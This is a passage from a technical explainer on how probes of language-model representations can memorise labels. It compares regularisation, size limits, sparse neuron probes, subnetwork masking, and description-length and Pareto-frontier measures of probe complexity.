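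RAPTOR tunes the L2 penalty $\lambda$, trying values from 100 times weaker to 10,000 times stronger than one divided by the number of training examples. Compared with the same probe fixed at that reference value, tuning raised test accuracy across six language models and six datasets by 3.08 points at the best layer and by 3.52 points on average over all layers. The gain was large for hate speech, where accuracy at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69.8 to 77.0 per cent. Tuning did not improve accuracy for statements about cities, where the fixed penalty already gave 99.8 per cent.

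At the best layer, RAPTOR also scored 3.96 points higher than a probe that uses the difference between the two class means, which is roughly what a very strong penalty would produce. The best $\lambda$ for most of these datasets therefore seems to lie between very weak and very strong.

Tuning made the directions more stable too. Gao and colleagues retrained each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the training and validation data each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty. Their theoretical analysis splits a probe's direction into a part of length $\alpha$ along the true direction and a part of length $\sigma$ at right angles to it, where $\sigma$ no longer refers to the Gaussian. If the second part is noise that differs from one training set to the next, two probes have a similarity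 of about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}$$

A similarity of 0.90 would mean that the true part is three times as long as the noise. But any two runs in the experiment shared most of their training data, so part of the agreement may come from the shared examples. The difference between class means was even more stable, with a similarity of 0.99, but less accurate.

Gao and colleagues did not train probes on random labels, so their results do not test memorisation directly. The gain in accuracy does show that tuning reduced overfitting to individual examples, since a stored label for one headline is of little use on another. But the probes may still have stored labels for people, places or topics that recur in the test data.

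The closest test of this was the check with new subjects described earlier, where RAPTOR did about as well as before. On factual statements, its lead over xRFM, a more flexible non-linear method, shrank from 1.94 points to 0.01, mainly because xRFM did much better on new subjects. Misleading memorised subjects may have hurt xRFM more under the ordinary split. The check did not include the fixed-penalty probe, so it remains unknown whether tuning $\lambda$ made the linear probe memorise any less.

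## Limiting a probe's size: rank, width, inputs and masks

Unlike an L2 penalty, a limit on a probe's size makes some functions impossible for it to express. Hewitt and Liang got their most selective part-of-speech probes by making them much smaller than most researchers did.

### Low rank and narrow hidden layers

A linear probe's rank can be limited by factorising its weight matrix as $A = LR$, where $R$ reduces the representation to $\ell$ numbers. The matching limit for an MLP is its width, the number of hidden units. With $\ell$ hidden units, the first layer $W_1$ also reduces the representation to $\ell$ numbers, but a ReLU then acts on them before $W_2$ computes the scores.

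ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries. With 45 tags, and counting the constants, the probes have these sizes and scores:

| Probe | Parameters | Real tags (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full rank | 46,125 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,735 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1, width 1,000 | 1,070,045 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1, width 10 | 10,745 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
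| MLP-2, width 1,000 | 2,071,045 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP-2, width 10 | 10,855 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Reducing MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to 10 removes 99 per cent of its parameters. This lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang concluded that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units are needlessly large. They tried widths of 2, 4, 10 and 45 and used selectivity to choose among them. One sentence of their paper gives the chosen MLP width as 45, but the caption of the results table and the summary of findings give 10.

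Ten hidden units are enough for the real tags, which depend on features that many words share. With random labels, the probe has to tell thousands of words apart using only those ten units.

Even so, 80.6 per cent is a high score on random labels, and higher than that of the full linear probe. Word frequencies help to explain this score. Suppose a text uses 40,000 word types, and the $r$-th most common word occurs $1/r$ times as often as the most common one, which is roughly true of English. The 4,000 most common words then make up 79 per cent of the text. Storing one of 45 labels takes at most 5.5 bits, so 4,000 labels take about 22,000 bits, or about two bits per weight in the small MLP. This is similar to the limit that Cover's theorem gives for a linear classifier with two labels, which is about two labels per weight. By this rough estimate, even 10,000 parameters can store labels for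 the words that make up most of the text.

In an MLP, rank and width are separate limits. If a probe has 1,000 hidden units but its matrix $W_1$ has rank 10, it uses only ten numbers computed from its input, but it can apply 1,000 different thresholds to them. Hewitt and Liang limited the width because training an MLP already requires choosing one.

### Fewer training sentences

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on only 4,000 or 400 of the 39,832 sentences, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a lookup table. In the earlier example with 70 nouns and 30 verbs, a probe trained on 20 of the words can learn the coordinate that separates nouns from verbs and then classify the other 80 correctly, whereas a probe that stores labels has them only for those 20.

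This made the probes for part-of-speech tagging more selective. But it considerably lowered accuracy on the real task for dependency edges, so the rules for finding a word's parent evidently take more examples to learn.

Training a probe on fewer sentences makes memorised labels less useful on the test set, but does not reduce the probe's capacity or stop it from storing them. The highest possible control score falls because more of the test words are new and the probe can only guess their labels. The probe may even depend more on the words it has seen. In the Charles University experiment, the gap between seen and unseen words was largest with the smallest training set.

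### Two labels and few inputs

Many probes on current language models have only two labels, such as true and false. Their predictions depend only on the difference between the two rows of $A$, which is a single direction, so they already have rank one and a rank limit has no effect. With 4,096 inputs, such a probe can still fit any labelling of 2,000 prompts in general position. A researcher has to limit its inputs to reduce its capacity.

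One way is to project the activations onto their first few principal components and train the probe on those. Another is a *$k$-sparse* probe, a linear classifier in which at most $k$ weights differ from zero. There are $2^{2000}$ ways to give 2,000 prompts one of two labels. Cover's formula shows how many of them each probe can reproduce at most:

| Inputs to the probe | Labellings it can reproduce |
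|---|---|
| All 4,096 entries | $2^{2000}$ (all) |
| The best 16 of 4,096 entries | at most about $2^{280}$ |
| The first 16 principal components | at most about $2^{132}$ |
| The best single entry | at most about $2^{24}$ |

Part of a sparse probe's capacity comes from the choice of inputs, since there are about $2^{148}$ ways to pick 16 entries out of 4,096. Keeping only the top principal components adds no such capacity, because the researcher finds them without using the labels. But it can discard the property being probed for if the activations vary little along the direction that encodes it.

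#### Probes on individual neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used $k$-sparse probes to find which neurons of a language model respond to a property. They tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes took MLP activations from just after the non-linear step, which acts on each neuron separately. This makes single neurons more likely to represent single properties. Elsewhere in the network, a property could just as well lie along any direction, so limiting the probe to a few entries would make little sense.

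Finding the best $k$ neurons is a hard search problem. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of these. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until $k$ were left.

Some single neurons were very good detectors. One responded almost only to French text. Setting such a neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely affected other text. This shows that the model uses the neuron, which a high probe score alone could not have shown. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

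Other properties needed several neurons. On the probing data, many single neurons picked out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, but in a much wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Researchers use the term *superposition* when a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a different combination of them. A one-neuron probe can therefore score highly on the probing data using a neuron that also responds to unrelated phrases.

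Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have too little capacity to construct a representation of their own. The table above supports this for arbitrary labels, but a sparse probe can still pick a neuron that represents something merely correlated with the property. The neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports mostly responded to any text about the sport, and the apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

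A good score with several neurons is also ambiguous. If three neurons together identify living female footballers, the model may represent that category in superposition, or it may have separate neurons for *living*, *female* and *footballer* that the probe combines. In the second case, the probe has built the category itself, even with only three weights. Sparse probes can also miss neurons that matter to the network if those neurons add no information beyond what the chosen ones provide.

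#### Do fewer inputs make a better probe?

If dense probes memorise a lot, a probe with few inputs should do better when there is little training data or many labels are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 two-class datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a linear probe on those. They compared these probes with ordinary probes trained on all the activations, including a linear one with a tuned L2 penalty.

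The sparse probes brought no consistent improvement, even with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or up to half of the training labels flipped. On test data that differed from the training data, for instance in language, the ordinary linear probe often did better. Among the sparse probes, those with more features scored higher.

Using fewer inputs sometimes helped probes on unfamiliar data. For three tasks, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 for spotting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. For recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

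These results are good evidence that a dense linear probe with a tuned penalty can be an accurate detector, even when it has enough weights to fit any labelling of its training set. They are weaker evidence about the effect of limiting the number of inputs, because the sparse probes also used different features and the autoencoder may have lost some information. Kantamneni and colleagues did not use control tasks, so the scores do not show how much of the task either kind of probe learned itself.

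### Directions from class means

An even simpler probe does not search for weights at all. It takes the average activation vector of each class and uses the difference between them as its direction:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Marks and Tegmark introduced this method, which leaves only the threshold to choose, as *mass-mean probing* in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used it to find directions that separate true from false statements.

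A difference-of-means probe has no weights to optimise, but it can still memorise labels, because the two class averages that define its direction depend on every training label and every entry of the activations. With 1,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it gets about 98 per cent of random training labels right. A linear probe approaches the same direction under a very strong L2 penalty when both classes are equally common.

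The method also misses some properties that an ordinary linear probe finds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a logistic probe uses all the training activations to find a good boundary, which helps when the class averages do not show the best direction. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, an unrelated quantity $z$ is $+3$ or $-3$, and the representation is $(y+z,\; z)$. The class averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the mass-mean probe uses only $y+z$. This sum always has the same sign as $z$, so a probe with its threshold halfway between the averages is right half the time. A trained linear probe can recover $y$ every time by subtracting the second entry from the first.

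In recent experiments the two methods often perform similarly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, and mass-mean probes did reasonably well. MLPs did worse than the best linear probes despite their extra capacity.

The simpler direction can also hold up better on new kinds of text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested both methods on medical questions in several styles of writing, using four language models. The differences were small except in a style labelled "note", where the difference of means had a higher AUROC on all four models, by 0.070 on average. When the probes used the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question, the gap in that style grew to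 0.118. This may be because logistic regression had relied on details of the training text that were no longer useful in notes.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) projected activations with 1,024 entries onto a single direction and kept essentially all of a full linear probe's performance at telling reasoning from memorisation. This is weaker evidence for small probes than it may sound, because a linear probe with two labels also uses only one direction. A direction with 1,024 entries can store many labels, however few dimensions remain after the projection. The paper's control, a probe trained on shuffled labels, scored 48.75 per cent on held-out data, but as explained earlier, such a control cannot reveal memorisation.

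Leask and Al Moubayed limit a linear probe's direction by rewriting it as a weighted sum of as few as ten activation vectors, and report that the probe still performs the task. If the ten vectors come from 2,000 training prompts, such a probe can reproduce at most about $2^{177}$ of the $2^{2000}$ possible labellings of those prompts. This limits memorisation even though the direction may have thousands of non-zero entries.

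### Masks over the network's own weights

All of these probes add new weights to the network. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) instead sets some of BERT's weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged, looking for a part of the model that already performs the task.

Each weight $\phi_i$ gets a mask $z_i$, and the network uses $\phi_i z_i$ in its place. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so during training the mask is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on an adjustable parameter $\theta_i$:

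$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i + \ln u_i - \ln(1-u_i)}{\beta}\right), \qquad z_i = \min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s_i - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ maps its input into the same range, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the masks tend towards 0 or 1. Stretching $s_i$ slightly beyond that range and then clipping it back makes many masks exactly 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the $\theta_i$ to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the expected share of nonzero masks.

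By default, one mask covers all the weights leading into a neuron. For comparison, Cao and colleagues trained an MLP on the output of the unmasked network. They also tested both probes on two randomised versions of BERT. One kept the trained word embeddings and reset everything above them, and the other reset everything. The scores are accuracy for part of speech, the share of words with the correct parent and relation for dependencies, and F1 for names:

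| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Embeddings kept | All reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependencies | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependencies | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

On dependencies, the mask scored 10 points higher than the MLP on trained BERT and 3 points lower on the fully reset model, so it recovered more of what BERT had encoded and learned slightly less of the task itself. The same pattern holds for names, but for part of speech the mask also scored higher than the MLP on the random networks.

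Cao and colleagues measured a probe's size in bits. A mask entry is either on or off, so it takes one bit, while a weight in the MLP is a real number and takes between 1 and 32 bits. BERT has 72 square weight matrices with 768 rows each. One mask entry per neuron takes 55,296 bits, and one per weight would take about 42 million. With one entry per matrix, or 72 bits, masking still scored high on part of speech and dependencies. The MLP's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits, even at one bit per weight.

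Both methods also train a classification layer on top of the network, so the probe has more parameters than the 72 mask bits. For the 17 universal part-of-speech tags, a linear layer on BERT's output has about 13,000 weights. If every mask is on, the probe is an ordinary linear probe. So the result means that a linear probe does well when it can also switch off whole matrices, not that 72 bits are enough to learn part-of-speech tagging. The comparison with the MLP is fairer, since both probes have the same kind of layer on top.

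A mask can also learn a task itself: Cao and colleagues cite Mallya and colleagues, who taught an image network new tasks by masking its weights. Low scores on random networks do not rule this out in trained BERT, because resetting the weights also disables the probe, as it did with prompting on a random GPT-2. Training a mask on random labels with trained BERT would test this more directly.

Masking also changes what the network computes. Suppose one part of a network adds a property to a layer's output and another part subtracts it. The layer's original output then contains no trace of the property, even though the weights can compute it. A mask that switches off the second part makes the property readable.

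The penalty on the mask needs tuning as well. Raising its strength from 1 to 25 cut the score for names from 30.83 to 3.41 on the fully reset model, but also from 87.94 to 72.26 on trained BERT. At a strength of 125, the score for dependency parsing on trained BERT fell to 74.49, below the MLP's score.

### Parameters and capacity

Parameter count is a convenient measure of a probe's size, but the probe's capacity can be much larger or smaller than the count suggests. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the standard measure of capacity for two labels, the *VC dimension*. It is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with a constant term, it is one more than the number of inputs.

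A family of classifiers with a single parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* proves this for the classifier that predicts the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$. However the points $x_i = 2\pi \cdot 10^{-i}$ are labelled with $+1$ and $-1$, the classifier gets every label right if $\omega$ is half the sum of 1 and the values $10^i$ for all points $i$ labelled $-1$. For three points with the labels $-1, +1, -1$, this gives $\omega = \frac{1}{2}(1 + 10 + 1{,}000) = 505.5$. The sine wave has gone through 50.55, 5.055 and 0.5055 cycles at the three points. A sine is negative in the second half of each cycle, so the signs are negative, positive and negative.

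The labels are stored in the digits of $\omega$, and each new point needs another digit. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a real probe could memorise only a limited number of labels this way. The example also depends on specially placed points, but it shows that the number of parameters alone does not limit what a classifier can memorise. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, has no trained weights and can reproduce any labelling of distinct training examples.

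For ordinary probes, the number of weights is a better guide, but still a rough one. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) notes that, by this measure, a linear and a non-linear model of the same size are equally complex, although the non-linear one can often express more. For example, Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 linear probe and their MLP with ten hidden units differ by only ten parameters, yet the MLP learned 80.6 per cent of the control labels and the linear probe 64.0 per cent.

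The parameter count can also be far too high. A linear probe written as $LR$ with $\ell = 1{,}000$ has just over a million parameters, almost exactly as many as the large MLP, but it can express only what a plain weight matrix with 46,080 entries can. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, count parameters only for MLPs in their probing software and use the nuclear norm, as an approximation to the rank, for linear probes. They also advise comparing representations of the same length, because shorter ones may reach their highest accuracy with a simpler probe and so appear better.

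### What a small probe can still compute or miss

Limits on size work against memorisation because a lookup table grows with the number of words, while a rule does not. An MLP needs only two hidden units to compute XOR from two bits, and one with ten units has room for five separate XORs, so the limit that removed 99 per cent of MLP-1's parameters would not stop it from computing a property like XOR itself. A linear probe with few inputs cannot compute XOR, but it can still add up features that the network keeps separate, as in the case of the footballers.

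The same limits can hide properties that the network does represent. The original linear probe on Othello-GPT largely missed the board state because its labels did not match the model's own categories, and a smaller probe could only have done worse. MLP probes outperformed bilinear probes on ELMo's dependency edges, so bilinear probes may miss some of its information about syntax, but the MLPs could also learn most of the random edges.

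## Charging for complexity: description length and accuracy-complexity curves

A researcher who caps a probe's size has to pick the cap in advance, and a low cap can make the probe miss properties that the network represents. The alternative is to let probes vary in size and count their complexity against them. Description-length probing measures complexity and prediction errors in bits and adds them. Pareto probing instead plots one against the other.

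### Labels as a message

Voita and Titov treat probing as data compression. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same trained probe, an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label that the probe gives probability $p$. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with 0.99 takes 0.0145 bits. The total is the probe's cross-entropy loss, measured in bits. Without a probe, each label takes $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits, if there are 45 possible tags.

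But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message must also let him reconstruct it. The *description length* covers both parts. A lookup table for thousands of words takes many more bits to describe than a simple rule.

Measuring in bits also takes account of the probe's confidence, which an L2 penalty can reduce without lowering accuracy. In the earlier example with 100 word types, a probe trained with a very strong penalty still had 100 per cent accuracy on random labels, although it gave the correct labels a probability of only 50.01 per cent. With that probe, Alice would still need about one bit to send each label, almost the same as without it.

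### Online coding

In *online* coding, Alice never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the kind of probe, its initial weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both then train on those labels, which gives them identical probes, and Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the length is

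$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent, so they train ten probes in all.

In an invented example with four tags and 64 tokens, the first 16 tokens are all different words and the other 48 repeat them. On the real task, the probe gradually learns a rule that covers new words. On the control task, it can only store the random tag of each word it has seen.

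| Tokens | Real: probability of correct tag | Real: bits | Control: probability of correct tag | Control: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 9–16 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 16.0 |
| 17–32 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 33–64 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 13.9 | | 32.7 |

Both probes reach perfect accuracy on these words, but the random tags take more than twice as many bits to encode. The final probe's loss on all 64 tokens is 0.9 bits. Subtracting it leaves 13.0 bits for the real task and 31.8 for the control, which Voita and Titov interpret as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A table that lists one of four tags for each of 16 words takes 32 bits, so describing the control probe takes about as many bits as the table it has memorised.

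*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this cost as the area under the learning curve above its final level. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) strengthened the interpretation by proving that, for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

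Storing a label takes bits only once. If the same 16 words filled another 64 tokens, both totals would rise by just 0.9 bits. Voita and Titov also report *compression*, the length without a probe divided by the length with one. For the random tags, compression would rise from 3.9 to 7.6, although the probe would have stored nothing new. High compression alone does not rule out memorisation, so a control task on the same data is still useful.

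### Variational coding

Alice can also send the weights first and then the labels. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, so *variational* coding replaces the exact weights with a distribution $\beta$, which is wide for weights that need little precision. Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$ before training, and the length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[B(\theta)\big]$$

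The first term is the cost of the probe. In the second, $B(\theta)$ is the number of bits that the labels cost with weights $\theta$, averaged over the weights that $\beta$ could produce. Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ gives the weight a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$. The weight then costs

$$\log_2\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{\mu^2+s^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}$$

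bits. With $\sigma = 1$, a weight of 1 that has to be accurate to about 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, while a weight that the probe doesn't use can keep its prior distribution and costs nothing. The $\mu^2$ in the formula is an L2 penalty. Ordinary weight decay includes that part but leaves out the charge for precision.

Voita and Titov used a different prior that favours weights of exactly zero, so that training removes whole neurons. The prior determines which probes count as simple, and in *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that one can always "hack" it. For instance, a prior centred on the weights of a finished lookup table would let a probe memorise while adding almost nothing to the description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes asymptotically optimal codes for transformers to make such choices less arbitrary, but asymptotic optimality does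 not determine how long a small probe's description should be.

Online coding needs no explicit prior, but its result depends on the architecture, the training procedure, the block sizes and the order of the examples. It is also closely related to the Bayesian evidence. If the probe averaged its predictions over all possible weights, the total code length for sending labels one at a time would be exactly the negative logarithm of the evidence.

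### Real tags, random tags and random networks

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using MLP-2, one of the least selective probes. The lengths are in kilobits for about 950,000 training tokens:

| ELMo layer | Online: real | Online: control | Variational: real | Variational: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (context-free) | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
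| 2 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracy was less than six points lower on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags, yet their code was about 1.7 times as long. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

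The control lengths are plausible for a lookup table. If the text has 40,000 word types, listing a tag for each takes at most 220 kilobits. The online code was 302 kilobits long on layer 0 and longer on the higher layers, because word identity is harder to extract from them. The control length therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, as a control score does.

The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. On layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Training determined these sizes, whereas Hewitt and Liang had found small probes by trying several sizes.

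The two codes mostly agreed, although Blier and Ollivier had found in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) that variational codes compressed image labels poorly compared with online codes. They called the reason an open problem. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the poor compression.

They then compared trained ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The online lengths, again in kilobits, were:

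| Task | Word vectors only | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituent labels | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency labels | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Names | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, random and trained layers differed by only 2.1 points in accuracy, at 95.7 and 97.8 per cent, but the random layers needed about 50 per cent more bits. The table also shows that random layers can save bits over word vectors alone, even though they have learned nothing. For dependency labels, they saved 69 of the 101 kilobits that trained ELMo saved, presumably because they mix in information about neighbouring words. For constituents, they saved only 68 of 579 kilobits.

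The one exception to the overall pattern was on coreference, where the variational code was slightly longer for trained layer 2 (56.8 kilobits) than for the random layers (54.3 kilobits).

### The amount of data can change the ranking

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that description length can favour different representations at different dataset sizes. In its theoretical example, each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. The two representations compared are the label, sometimes flipped, and the raw input.

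If $d = 100$ and the first representation, a noisy label, is wrong 10 per cent of the time, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits, however much data there is. With the raw input, a probe that can solve systems of equations needs one bit for each of 100 independent examples and none after that. The raw input therefore gives the shorter code only after about 213 examples.

The first network had nearly finished computing the property, while in the second case the probe does all of the computation. With enough data, the second case still has the shorter description length, because encoding the rule takes a fixed number of bits, while encoding errors takes more with every new example. An ordinary MLP would need many more examples to learn this rule, which would delay the switch but not prevent it. A short code is therefore better evidence against memorisation than against a probe that computes the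 property itself.

The ranking also changed in practice. Whitney and colleagues repeated the ELMo experiment with different amounts of data, measuring length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| ELMo layer | 461 examples | 474,838 examples | Surplus above a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | more than 40,883 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 |

With few examples, the context-free layer looked best. The last column is their remedy, the *surplus description length*. The researcher sets a target loss $\varepsilon$, and the measure adds up only the loss above it:

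$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples. Once the probe reaches the target, more data no longer changes the result. If it never does, the measure gives only a lower bound, as for layer 0. The researcher still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and in the 100-bit example a target below 0.47 bits would rule out the noisy label altogether.

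### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used online coding to measure how easily a probe can learn a person's gender from language models' representations of their biography. In BERT, RoBERTa and a newer model, JINA, gender became harder to extract up to a layer near the end, but was easiest to extract from the last layer. At the layer where gender was hardest to extract, a copy of the network with random weights allowed more compression than the trained one. Biographies often contain words like *she* or *his*, and a random network can preserve them. Methods for removing gender bias sometimes made gender easier to extract, even when they reduced bias in the model's output.

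*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also use description-length probes to evaluate explanation methods that highlight which parts of the context influenced a model's answer.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses online coding with random labels to study Chronos, a time series model, and treats any compression of those labels as a sign of memorisation. This control cannot work as intended if every example gets its own random label. Online coding encodes each label before the probe trains on it, so even a probe with unlimited memory cannot be expected to compress them. Memorised labels save bits only if they recur, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

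In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to fine-tuning, where the whole language model trains on new examples. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches the model a new ability or only brings out one it already had, which resembles the question about probes. Their measure is the online length minus the length the final model would need to encode the same number of *new* examples. They prove that it is zero on average when training and test labels are random and independent. It would not be zero for a control task, because the labels memorised in training also apply to the test data. In the invented example, it would be the full 31.8 bits.

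None of these lengths shows that a network uses the property, but there is some evidence of a connection. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties with shorter descriptions were more likely to guide a model's predictions.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length adds a probe's errors and complexity into one score, with a fixed weighting between them. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to show the trade-off by training many probes on each representation and plotting each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form the representation's *Pareto frontier*.

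Pimentel and colleagues compare representations by the area under the frontier, called the *Pareto hypervolume*. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and three probes have accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.88 at complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The third probe is less accurate and more complex than the second, so it is not on the frontier. The area is $0.3\times0.80 + 0.5\times0.90 = 0.69$. They advise against reporting the area without the curve, because the area alone doesn't show at which complexities a representation does well.

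They measured complexity in several ways. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix $W$ or its nuclear norm $\lVert W\rVert_*$. Minimising the loss plus $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_*$ corresponds to a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda\lVert W\rVert_*}$, whereas the L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so they cut the complexity axis off at 400. A different cut-off would give different areas.

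For MLPs, they shuffled the labels of the training tokens, trained a probe of the same design on them, and used its accuracy on that training data as the measure of complexity. Two tokens of the same word can have different labels here, unlike in a control task. This measure works for any probe, but it depends on the representation. If a representation has one vector per word type, no probe can give different labels to two tokens of the word *the*, whereas BERT's vectors distinguish them. The same MLP can therefore count as more complex on BERT just because BERT's vectors contain more detail.

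### Why one-hot vectors beat BERT

Judging representations only by how well the simplest probes perform would favour one-hot vectors for part-of-speech labelling. Among linear probes with small nuclear norms, those trained on one-hot vectors were the most accurate in every language tested. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors together outperformed BERT across the whole range of norms. Neither kind of vector takes the sentence into account, so Pimentel and colleagues call it nonsensical to say that they encode more linguistic structure than BERT.

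They attribute the result to the importance of word identity. A dictionary already labels most words correctly, and a very simple probe can use little beyond the identity of the word, which is what a one-hot vector provides.

The way they trained the probes probably contributed too. As noted earlier, training could adjust the one-hot vectors, which did not count towards the probe's complexity. It could therefore store each word's label in its vector, so that the weight matrix only had to read it off. The areas for Finnish parts of speech fit this explanation:

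| Vectors | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| fastText | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| One-hot | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

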